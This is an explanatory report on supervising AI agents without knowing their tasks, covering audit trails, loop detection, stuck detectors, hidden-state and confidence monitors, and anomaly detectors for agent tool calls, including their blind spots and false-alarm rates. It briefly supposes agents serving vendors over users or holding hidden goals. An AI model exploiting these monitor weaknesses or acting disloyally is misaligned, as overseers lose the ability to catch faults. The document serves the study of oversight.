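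The reasons for expecting human signals to be informative do not apply to AI systems. Pentland thinks that people used nonverbal signals for hundreds of thousands of years before they had language, and that they still produce them largely unconsciously. A language model has no such history. The speed of its replies may depend on how busy the computers are, and their length may depend on how its developers trained it. The finding that speakers with a varied tone of voice tend to get worse deals is no reason to expect the same of an AI model that uses a lot of exclamation marks. Researchers would have to collect results from AI agents to find out which patterns go with success, and they might have to do it again for each new model.

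Pentland later co-authored *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 paper in *Nature* by Iyad Rahwan and others that argues for a separate science of how AI systems behave. According to MIT IDE's *How to Study Machine Behavior* (2019), the paper calls for a research programme that draws on all the sciences, and explores the technical, legal and institutional constraints on that research.

Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, another co-author, explain the idea in the Nautilus article *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* by comparing it to the study of animal behaviour, which can proceed without a full account of animal physiology. The internal states of many AI systems are hard to interpret, and companies keep others secret. Some behaviour also appears only when systems interact with the world and with one another, as when trading programs operate in the same market. For these reasons, they argue,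 researchers should observe AI systems and experiment on them, without necessarily referring to their internal mechanisms.

This goes a little further than Pentland's essay, because an experimenter chooses the inputs instead of waiting for them to appear in a log. The argument from secrecy helps Pentland less than it might seem, because a company that will not reveal how its system works may also not want to hand over the complete record of decisions that his auditors need before they can start.

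Rahwan and Cebrian also cite work by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, which they take to show that nobody can guarantee certain properties of a program without running it. But Turing's result also limits people who run the program and observe its behaviour. He showed that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Someone who has watched a program run for a week still does not know if it will stop the next day.

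They add a caution, which also applies to the badge research, that machines may behave in qualitatively different ways from people and animals. Methods for studying people or animals may still be useful, but researchers should not assume that the same behaviour means the same thing in a machine.

### Audit trails and trustworthy agents

Pentland's more recent proposals keep the record of inputs and outputs and add institutions that would use it. MIT IDE's *Alex Pentland Talks About the Realities of the AI Age* (2023) reports that he advised businesses to keep good audit logs because AI was going to be regulated. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025), he said that AI should have audit trails "just as we have with money". He wants the audit trails to be public so that anyone can check whether a company is cheating them or an AI is making bad decisions.

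He also wants sellers of AI services to be liable for the harm those services cause, with the audit trail making it easy to collect compensation. He models this on electricity, which few laws address directly, though a builder who installs the wrong wires can expect a lawsuit. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm, although the audit would happen only after it occurred. Making the records public would also worsen the privacy problem with Pentland's audits, but leaving out applicants' incomes might stop outsiders from judging the loans.

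Many systems do not yet offer the access that such audits need. InfoCom's *Μελέτη του MIT αποκαλύπτει κινδύνους στα συστήματα agentic AI* (2026) describes a study of 30 widely used agent systems. Twelve had no way to monitor usage, and for many business agents it was unclear whether anyone could follow their actions in real time.

Boston Global Forum's *Designing Trust into the Age of AI Agents* (2026) summarises a speech in Tokyo in which Pentland said that trust depends on identity, permission and predictability. When an agent acts for someone, people need to know who or what they are dealing with, whether a human authorised the action, and whether the agent will do what they expect. A good log could establish identity and permission. Predictability is harder to establish because past actions may not show what the agent would do in an unusual case, just as past loan decisions may not show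 how a system would treat an unusual applicant.

Pentland also leads a Stanford project on whether agents serve their users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* warns that companies may optimise agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives. If an agent buys its user an expensive kettle, the purchase alone doesn't show disloyalty. But if the record of the agent's inputs includes a cheaper offer for the same kettle, an auditor can ask why the agent ignored it. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a framework the project commissioned, therefore evaluates what Greenwood calls "observable contractual loyalty". An agent could still have a hidden goal that hasn't yet affected its purchases.

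*Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026) concentrates on trade and finance, where Pentland has joined a group of academics working out the details of a US-China agreement on trustworthy agents. He thinks the technical path is reasonably clear because centuries of practice have produced general agreement about how trade and finance should work. He considers aligning AI with human values harder. In 2017, he said it was not too hard to tell whether an AI was doing the right thing by looking at its inputs and outputs. That is most plausible where people already agree on what the right thing is, which they may not in the case of the bank.

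Some of the dangers he lists in 2026 would not appear in the record of any one agent. He worries that huge numbers of legal agents could cause bank runs, price wars or market collapses. An agent that withdraws its owner's savings after hearing that a bank is in trouble has made a sensible decision, and an auditor who read its log would probably approve. To see the bank run, the auditor would need the logs of thousands of agents at once, and those logs probably belong to many different companies.

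## How can a supervisor tell that another system is going in circles?

Loops are easiest to detect in *deterministic* systems, where the current state completely determines the next one. If such a system returns to an earlier state, it will repeat what it did the first time, so it will keep returning to that state and never stop. A supervisor only has to check that two states are equal, and doesn't need to know what either of them means.

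If a system goes through the states 2, 5, 7, 3, 5, 7, 3, the second 5 proves that it will cycle through 5, 7 and 3 for ever. A supervisor could find the repeat by storing every state and comparing each new one with the list, but the list might get very long. An algorithm usually credited to the computer scientist Robert Floyd stores only two states at a time. It runs two copies of the system from the same starting point, one twice as fast as the other, and compares their states after each round.

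| Round (i) | Slow copy, after i steps | Fast copy, after 2i steps | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Once both copies are inside the cycle, they are in the same state whenever the gap between them is a multiple of the cycle's length, which is three here. The fast copy gets one step further ahead in each round, so the gap must eventually reach a multiple of three.

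A repeated state proves that a system is stuck in a cycle only if the supervisor compares complete states, including everything that affects what the system does next. If the comparison leaves out a hidden counter, for example, two states may look the same but lead to different behaviour. New outside input or a random choice can also take the system out of the cycle.

Even a valid proof shows only that the system will never stop, which isn't always a fault. Traffic lights, for example, are meant to repeat the same states forever. So the supervisor needs one small piece of information about the goal, namely whether the task is supposed to end.

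### The column of numbers

In *B-Brains*, Minsky described a system, B, that monitors another system, A, without knowing A's goals. He worried that B would interrupt A while A was adding up a long column of numbers, because the repeated additions would look to B like a loop.

| Step | Action | Rows left | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Add the next number | 3 | 4 |
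| 2 | Add the next number | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | Add the next number | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | Add the next number | 0 | 22 |

A supervisor with access only to the actions finds the same action four times in a row and raises a false alarm, while one that also has the last two columns finds no repeated state. In Minsky's example, B becomes a nuisance because it compares too little of what is happening in A.

However, the absence of a repeated state is weak evidence of progress. A system that keeps adding one to a number never returns to an earlier state and never finishes. The number of rows left is much better evidence because it is a *progress measure*, a quantity that must keep falling (or rising) if a process is getting nearer to its end. It is a whole number that drops at every step and cannot go below zero, so a process that starts with four rows must end within four steps. This guarantee depends on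 the number being whole, since the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on falls for ever without reaching zero. Floyd used falling quantities of this kind in a 1967 paper to prove that programs finish.

A supervisor can use the measure without understanding addition, by raising an alarm whenever the number fails to fall. With a column of 1,000 rows, either the addition ends within 1,000 steps or the alarm goes off. But someone who understood the task had to tell the supervisor which number to watch. The running total would have been a bad choice, because nobody knows its correct final value in advance. The measure also doesn't show whether A is adding correctly.

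The crudest measure of progress is the number of steps left before a fixed limit. In Fan and colleagues' harness, which has a 300-step limit, this number falls by one each turn, so every run ends. A supervisor can track it without knowing anything about the task, but it falls at the same rate when the agent is doing nothing useful.

Some agent programs lack even this protection. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searches the code of agent programs for loops with no reliable limit. It reported 74 possible cases in 6,549 projects, and manual checks confirmed 68. In one, a planning program requests a plan from a language model, fails to read the response, discards the error and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The figures don't show how many such loops the scanner missed.

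### What a record of the past can prove

Every process that ends has a progress measure, because the number of steps remaining can serve as one. The difficulty is finding a measure before the process ends. A method that could take any program and its input, and either produce a measure or correctly report that none exists, would also determine whether the program stops. Turing's 1936 result rules out such a method.

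The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

A real computer has finite memory, so if it receives no new input, it must eventually stop or repeat a state, and Floyd's algorithm would find the repeat. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a supervisor could wait a very long time. Turing's proof doesn't rule out methods that work on many programs, so a code scanner can be useful without being perfect.

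A supervisor that only watches a system also has the problem that its record is always finite. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this precise in their 1985 paper *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a requirement, P, as the set of runs that satisfy it. Here, α is a finite beginning of a run and β is a continuation.

- P is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has some beginning α such that αβ violates P for every β. An example is "never delete a file outside the project folder". Once the agent has deleted one, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable.
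- P is a *liveness property* if every α has at least one β such that αβ satisfies P. An example is "eventually fix the bug". However badly the agent has done so far, its next command might fix it.

A finite record can prove that a forbidden event has happened, but it cannot prove on its own that the system will never reach its goal. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a system's steps and halts it before a violation can therefore enforce only safety properties. Adding a deadline partly solves the problem. "Fix the bug within 300 steps" is a safety property, because an agent that hasn't fixed it by then has definitely failed.

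In the example at the start of this section, five states, one of them repeated, proved that the system would never finish only because the supervisor also knew that the system was deterministic and that the recorded states were complete. Those facts left only one possible continuation. Supervisors of language-model agents rarely know anything that rules out so much.

### Detectors for language-model agents

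An agent's model normally receives the history of the run as part of its input, and that history grows every turn, so the complete state never repeats. Most models' output is also partly random, so even an identical state might produce a different action. Detectors therefore compare selected parts of the record, and a match is evidence of a loop but doesn't prove that the loop will continue forever.

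*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor called LoopRoute, which watches an agent playing text games. The agent normally runs on Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. LoopRoute summarises the agent's current situation, including its location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. It leaves out the history and the step number because they change even when the agent is looping. If Jev has already taken an action twice in the same summarised situation and proposes it again, LoopRoute gives a language model control for up to two moves.

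This detection rule doesn't use the game's goal, but its designers had to choose details for each game, which required some knowledge of what mattered there. The stuck detector in OpenHands uses the same rules for every task, checking events since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold in the documentation |
|---|---|
| The same action produces the same result | 4 times |
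| The same action produces an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages with no user input or meaningful progress in between | 3 messages |
| Two action-and-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The agent repeatedly exceeds the amount of text its model can take in | None given |

The first rule handles some cases like the column of numbers because it compares results as well as actions. If an agent reads a long document by repeatedly asking for the next page, each page is different, so the rule doesn't apply. The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* would treat this agent as stuck because it turns each call's tool name and arguments, but not its result, into a short code and looks for repeated codes among the last 20 calls.

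A supervisor that looks only at a system's tool calls, and not at their results, could often mistake useful repetition for going in circles. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that require long series of tool calls. Of the calls that repeated an earlier one, 29.9% returned new information.

But comparing results isn't always enough. Suppose an agent starts a long test and checks every minute whether it has finished. It issues the same command and gets "still running" each time, so OpenHands' first rule flags it at the fourth check, even though waiting is the right thing to do. The test is progressing, but as with the column of numbers, the detector's record doesn't include the change.

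Detectors also differ in the kinds of loop they can recognise. An agent that cycles through three different successful actions doesn't match any of the patterns OpenHands documents. The 20-call window should catch it, because the repeated calls don't have to be consecutive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the agent's state has stayed the same for a set number of steps. This test wouldn't flag the column of numbers, but it would miss an agent that kept switching between two states.

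An agent may have good reason to return to an earlier state once, for example to try something else after reaching a dead end. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' behaviour, therefore counts a return as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats the same circuit. Its *loop ratio* is the share of all actions that belong to these repeated circuits. Suppose an agent walks from the kitchen to the hall and back twice, then goes to the garden and on to the shed. The second round trip accounts for two of its six moves, so its loop ratio is one third.

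### How often agents repeat themselves, and whether it matters

Repetition is one of the most common faults in agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* classified its agents' failures using MAST, a list of failure types that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed for multi-agent systems. It puts the prevalence of repeated steps at 15.7%, compared with 6.2% for stopping before finishing the task. Repeated steps were the most common failure for all three models the paper compared, with 86 instances for one model and 36 for another.

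An agent can repeat itself because it has lost the record of what it did. When its history gets too long, its harness may replace the older part with a summary. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated an identical call and got the same result at least once in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised it. They also removed the record of the most recent completed call from 300 of these histories. The model then immediately repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was still there.

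This gives an advantage even to a very simple supervisor that knows nothing about the task, because it can keep the complete log, which the agent no longer has. Forgetting doesn't explain all the repetition, though. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

A loop is a weak sign that a run will fail. Chen and colleagues report that, on average across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A supervisor that ended every run at its first exact repeat would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed. Loops also may not cause the failures, since difficult tasks might produce more of both.

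The connection was much stronger in MapReader, one of Yu and colleagues' games, in which the player finds things and carries them to the right place. Playing alone, Jev solved all 36 of the tasks in which it didn't repeat itself, but only three of the 64 in which it did. Yu and colleagues used a stricter rule than Chen and colleagues, counting a repetition only when Jev took the same action at least three times in the same observed situation. Jev may also be unusually bad at getting out of loops, because it cannot reason about why it is stuck.

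Stopping the repetition doesn't necessarily get the agent to its goal. Yu and colleagues replaced each of Jev's repeated choices with its next-best option. In MapReader, this reduced the number of actions past the repetition limit from 5,462 to 42, and the number of tasks solved rose from 39 to 62. But Jev still failed 38 tasks while hardly repeating itself. These failures are closer to what Minsky called wandering, and a loop detector would find almost no repetition in them.

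Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops. For each loop, they used the repeated call as an example of what not to do and the model's first later non-looping action as an example of what to do instead. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The training had mostly removed a warning sign of failure without making the model fail much less often. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops do seem to stop some models from completing tasks they otherwise could.

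Some failures also happen too quickly for a loop to form. Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute on a cooking game in which a player can ruin a necessary ingredient. GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, won all 100 games when it played alone. When it took over from Jev only after a loop, the pair won 83, and all 17 losses came after Jev did something that nobody could undo. A supervisor could enforce a rule against such actions, because "never ruin a necessary ingredient" is a safety property, but someone would have to tell it which ingredients were necessary.

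### Loops in a model's reasoning

Language models can also loop within their chains of thought, without taking any action. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a high-school mathematics contest to several models that write long chains of thought. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times.

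The results depended heavily on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses what to write next. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable option. One small model looped in 30% of its responses at this setting, while the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. The small model looped 51% of the time on the hardest problems and 13% of the time on the easiest.

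Pipis and colleagues explain this mathematically. Suppose that in a model's training examples, the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a return to the beginning follows 30% of the time. The correct step is one of five equally common options, but the model cannot learn to tell which, so it does best by giving each a probability of 14%. Returning to the beginning, at 30%, is then the most probable option, and at temperature zero the model chooses it every time. Small models that the researchers trained to find paths through a simple network looped in this way.

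On this account, a loop is a sign that the model cannot find the next step. Raising the temperature breaks up most loops, but Pipis and colleagues found that the small models' responses were still much longer than the larger model's. More randomness makes the model try other options but does not help it identify the right one.

Verbatim loops are fairly easy to detect. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses a program that flags a response if it ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 word pieces repeated at least three times. People judged 81 responses without knowing the program's verdicts. They disagreed with about 12% of its flags, and it missed about 18% of the responses they considered loops. These error rates could differ in ordinary use because the 81 responses were not a simple random sample.

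A supervisor might do better by catching the loop before the words start to repeat. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that models often go over the same ideas in different words before they begin to repeat whole statements. Their detector reads the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It gives each sentence a score, x, for how much its hidden states resemble those in a loop, and then updates a running total, S:

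S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − r)

Here r is the average score in reasoning that doesn't loop. If r is 1, the scores 3, 0, 0 give totals of 2, 1, 0, so the effect of a single high score soon fades, while the scores 3, 3, 3 give totals of 2, 4, 6. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a set level for several sentences in a row.

Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models, using tasks designed to provoke loops. It caught 64% to 76% of the loops in advance, on average about 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition started. It raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of the runs that didn't loop. When it could raise an alarm without waiting for the total to stay high, it caught 72% to 86% of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

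This detector is quite close to Minsky's B-brain, because it works from activity inside the model and doesn't interpret what the model is reasoning about. It had to learn to recognise loops from examples that someone had already identified. Once verbatim repetition had begun, similar classifiers could distinguish it from normal reasoning with over 99% accuracy, but by then a program that only compares text could often find it too, so the benefit of access to the model's internals is early warning.

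Duan and colleagues applied the early warning only to repeated statements, not repeated digits, because calculation often requires repetition. Minsky's column of numbers raises the same problem. A model working out a long decimal may correctly write the same digits many times, so repetition alone doesn't show whether it should have stopped. In their test tasks, they never asked for more than 500 digits. They could tell a long calculation from an endless one only because they knew how long the answer was supposed to be.

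## Which other faults show without knowledge of the task, and how many alarms are false?

A loop detector looks for a fault that its designers described in advance. In *anomaly detection*, the supervisor instead learns what a system's normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when the activity departs from it, so it could catch faults that nobody has thought of. But the alarm doesn't identify the fault. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats detecting an anomaly as a separate job from locating or explaining a failure. An unusual run may also not be a failure, since the system may just have received an unusual task.

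### Learning what is normal

An early detector of this kind, described in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996), recorded only *system calls*, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. It left out the arguments, so the record showed that a program had opened a file but not which file.

They then noted which calls normally follow which, and at what distance. Suppose a normal run consists of these eight calls:

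open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The call mmap places a file in memory and getrlimit looks up a limit on the program's resources, but the method makes no use of these meanings. Looking up to three places ahead gives this table:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
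| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose the next run is the same except that the fourth call is open instead of mmap. The run contains 18 pairs of calls up to three places apart, and four of them are missing from the table: open directly after open, open two places after read, getrlimit two places after open, and open three places after open. The mismatch rate is therefore 22%.

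Forrest and colleagues applied this method to sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the resulting table had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then attacked sendmail, and also a printing program for which they had built a separate table. These are the mismatch rates for a window of 11 calls:

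| Activity | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Attack that adds text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that uses an oversized error message | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack on the printing program | 2.2% |
| Attack through an old file-decoding feature | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Accounts that forward mail to each other in a circle | 2.3% |

Normal email produced essentially no mismatches, so every attack showed up as a departure from normal. But the forwarding circle, which is a user's mistake, produced a much higher mismatch rate than the decoding attack, which let an outsider change certain files. The size of the departure is therefore a poor guide to how serious the problem is.

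Some attacks would not show up in a record of system calls. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password makes the same calls as the account's owner. An attacker can also seize a file after a program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. If this causes no error, the program continues to make its normal calls.

The detector needed no description of email, but the researchers used their knowledge of email to choose the 112 messages. If they had left out a legitimate kind of message, the detector would have treated it as an anomaly. They did not measure how often this would happen with real users' mail, or choose a mismatch rate at which to raise an alarm. The table also described only one program in one configuration. Like the store of precursors Minsky imagined for his censors, it would be of little use for supervising anything else.

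### Erratic robots and steady ones

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) measured more directly what a supervisor misses without knowledge of the task. They divided robots' failures into erratic ones, in which the robot keeps changing its plan, and steady ones, in which it consistently does the wrong thing.

The robots learned by imitating human demonstrations. In a typical setting, a robot's controller plans 16 movements, carries out the first eight and then makes a new plan. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one, so a supervisor can compare them. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, something may be wrong.

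The controllers' choices are partly random, so two healthy plans can also differ. Agia and colleagues therefore generated a batch of plans each time and measured the statistical difference between consecutive batches. Their consistency detector adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

They set the threshold from successful runs, using a method called *conformal prediction*. Suppose a supervisor has the totals from 50 successful runs and uses the second highest as its threshold. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its total is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places would cause a false alarm, so the chance of one is 2 in 51, or about 4%. This requires no theory of how robots work, but it applies only to runs like the original 50 and doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector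 will catch.

The second detector was a commercial AI model that received a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the run so far, and judged whether the robot was failing. The combined system raised an alarm if either detector did.

| Test | Failures caught by consistency detector | Failures caught by task-aware detector | Failures caught by either | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
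| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Closing a box, steady failures | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Covering an object, steady failures | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

In the covering task, the robot could put the cover in the wrong place while its successive plans agreed with one another, so the consistency detector caught only 12% of these failures. The task-aware detector could miss erratic movements, which can be hard to spot on video. It was also slower, taking 21 seconds on average to detect an erratic failure when the researchers changed the size of the box, compared with 15 for the consistency detector. The chair test included only ten failures, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run.

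The task-aware detector used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models would probably do better. They would not help the consistency detector catch a misplaced cover, because its measurements contain no information about where the cover should go.

Agia and colleagues also tested detectors that compared the scene in front of the robot with scenes from successful runs. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the robot succeeded 41% of the time, but three of these detectors flagged all of these successes. The consistency detector flagged 7% of them. An unfamiliar situation is weak evidence of failure if the system can cope with it, so it seems better for a supervisor to monitor how the system responds.

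The consistency detector needs no task description, but someone who knew the task had to pick out successful runs for its examples. Agia and colleagues also removed runs in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way. If the robot had closed the box but damaged its lids, keeping that run would have trained the detector to treat such behaviour as normal. A little information about the goal therefore reaches the detector through its examples.

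Later papers disagree about whether a detector should also learn from failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) argues that it may be hard to collect examples of every way a robot can fail. Its method learns a score without any failure data and sets a threshold that varies during a run. It could detect kinds of failure it had not encountered before.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on both successes and failures, using the internal activity of robot models that take instructions in words. The detector outperformed the alternatives on tasks missing from its training data, and the paper concludes that a model's internal signs of success and failure are similar across tasks. This is encouraging for Minsky's idea that B could learn to recognise trouble from A's activity alone. But because the robot model is given instructions, its internal activity probably contains information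 about the goal. The detector may be using that information even without a description of the task.

### Using a model's own confidence

A supervisor can also look for moments when a language model is unsure what to write next. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

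C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

If k is 2 and the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, C is about 1.97. If they are both 0.5, C is about 0.69. The formula gives a higher number when one token is much more probable than the others, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number.

In a method called DeepConf, a model writes many chains of thought for the same problem, and the chains vote on the answer. DeepConf scores each chain by the model's confidence, without checking whether the argument makes sense. It averages confidence over stretches of up to 2,048 tokens and can use a chain's least confident stretch or its ending as the score. It then discards the lowest-scoring chains and gives confident chains more weight in the vote. DeepConf can also stop chains while the model is writing them. The model first finishes 16 chains to establish the normal level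 of confidence for that problem, and DeepConf then stops any later chain whose confidence falls below a threshold.

On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the model GPT-OSS-120B answered 91.8% of problems correctly with one chain of reasoning. A majority vote of 512 chains raised this to 97.0%, and counting only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings raised it to 99.9%. Stopping chains early cut token use by up to 84.7% while maintaining accuracy. But the early-stopping version also starts no new chains once most of the finished ones agree, so the reduction may not be due entirely to confidence.

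The method's weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong. Suppose 300 of 512 chains reach the right answer with low confidence, while the other 212 share a misreading of the question and reach the same wrong answer with high confidence. The right answer would win a simple vote, but the wrong one would win if DeepConf kept only the most confident 10%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on so few chains is risky if the model is biased. On another contest, HMMT 2025, keeping the 10% with the most confident endings reduced GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, although the same rule raised a smaller model's from 69.6% to 83.9%. Keeping 90% of the chains avoided the loss but gave much smaller gains.

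It's also not certain that DeepConf's score measures the quality of reasoning. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on 8,000 chains from a small model. On competition problems, when one chain was correct and another was incorrect, the correct one had the higher score 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But preferring the shorter chain picked the correct one 71.5% of the time. On easier school problems, the figures were 62.5% for the score and 63.6% for length. After Mallappa corrected for length, the score did no better than guessing on either set.

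The reason is partly statistical. A long chain has more opportunities to contain a stretch of very low confidence, just as the coldest day in ten years will usually be colder than the coldest day in one, even if the climate hasn't changed. Mallappa also found that stopping unconfident chains was no better than generating fewer chains. With half the full amount of compute, generating fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy on the competition problems, while the best early-stopping rule gave 88.4%.

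Mallappa's results suggest that anyone who proposes a sophisticated content-blind signal should first compare it with a crude one such as length. They do not show that DeepConf fails where Fu and colleagues reported gains, because Mallappa used easier problems than they did and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-OSS-120B.

### Anomalies in agents' logs

An agent's tool calls resemble a program's system calls, so the 1996 method might work on them too. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, made a similar comparison using 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed the arguments that the agent sent to its tools, falsified the tools' replies, or done both.

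Zavrak gave one version of a detector the name of each tool, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the reply. Given a normal session and an attacked one, this version ranked the attacked session as more suspicious 64% of the time. A version that used the text of the arguments and replies did so 92% of the time, and a different kind of classifier using the same text did so 97.5% of the time.

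Ignoring arguments worked better in 1996 because of how the attacks operated. Making a program run new code, or pushing it into an unusual error, is likely to change the order of its system calls, whereas replacing one file name with another may not change the order of an agent's tool calls. Even with access to the text, the detector caught only 37% of the attacks that changed only arguments, apparently because such a small change is hard to tell from normal variation.

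The text-free version seemed much better, at 90%, when the same tasks appeared in both its training and its test. It had learned which tools went with which tasks, but this didn't help with new ones. This is a serious problem for a supervisor meant to serve many tasks.

Zavrak trained these detectors on labelled examples of attacks, which made the task easier than pure anomaly detection, but the text-free version still did badly. But reading the text may help less than these results suggest. All the attacks were on one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. Attacks that make an agent use different tools might also be easier to detect without the text.

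Several other recent detectors read at least some of the content. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning, which companies may keep confidential. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that older anomaly detection methods miss differences of meaning in agents' plans. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that even with access to the content, general-purpose language models struggle to distinguish faulty runs from normal ones, and that a model trained on deliberately altered runs does better.

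A change to the application can also change what counts as normal and so cause false alarms. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring groups of agents, tests this by changing the application after the detector has learned what is normal. The reported figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 27% of normal runs after a change to an agent, and 89% after a change to a tool. It still caught every real anomaly after the tool change, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

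### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Axelsson (2000) argued in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this limits intrusion detectors more than anything else. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones.

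The same calculation works for AI agents. Let p be the share of sessions that are faulty, d the share of faulty sessions that the detector catches, and f the share of healthy sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million sessions, its alarms would look like this:

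| Faulty sessions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 200,000 | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |

If 100 of the million sessions were faulty, a reviewer would have to check about 112 alarms to find each real fault. Catching all 100 faults would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the 999,900 healthy sessions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%.

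The detectors in this section are far from that. Agia and colleagues' consistency detector had false-alarm rates from 3% to 10%, depending on the test. Zavrak's best classifier caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. If 100 sessions in a million were attacks, it would raise about 93 real alarms and 71,000 false ones. This would not be apparent from its test data, because 86% of the sessions in it were attacks.

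It would also be hard to show that a detector's false-alarm rate was as low as 0.009%. In the ranking method Agia and colleagues used, the strictest threshold is the highest total among the successful runs collected. If there are M of these runs, a new successful run has a 1 in (M + 1) chance of causing a false alarm, so guaranteeing a rate of 0.009% would require about 11,000 of them. Agia and colleagues had 50 for each simulated task and ten for the real chair. After a change like the ones in *LumiMAS*, the supervisor might have to collect a new set of runs.

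A false-alarm rate also depends on whether the supervisor counts steps or whole sessions. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step will raise at least one in about 95% of healthy 300-step sessions. Agia and colleagues avoided this by setting their threshold from the totals of complete runs.

A much smaller share of alarms are false when faults are common, as repetition is in some agents. False alarms also matter less if the supervisor only sends a reminder. If 100 sessions in a million are faulty, ending every flagged run would destroy good work in about 10,000 sessions to stop 90 faulty ones.

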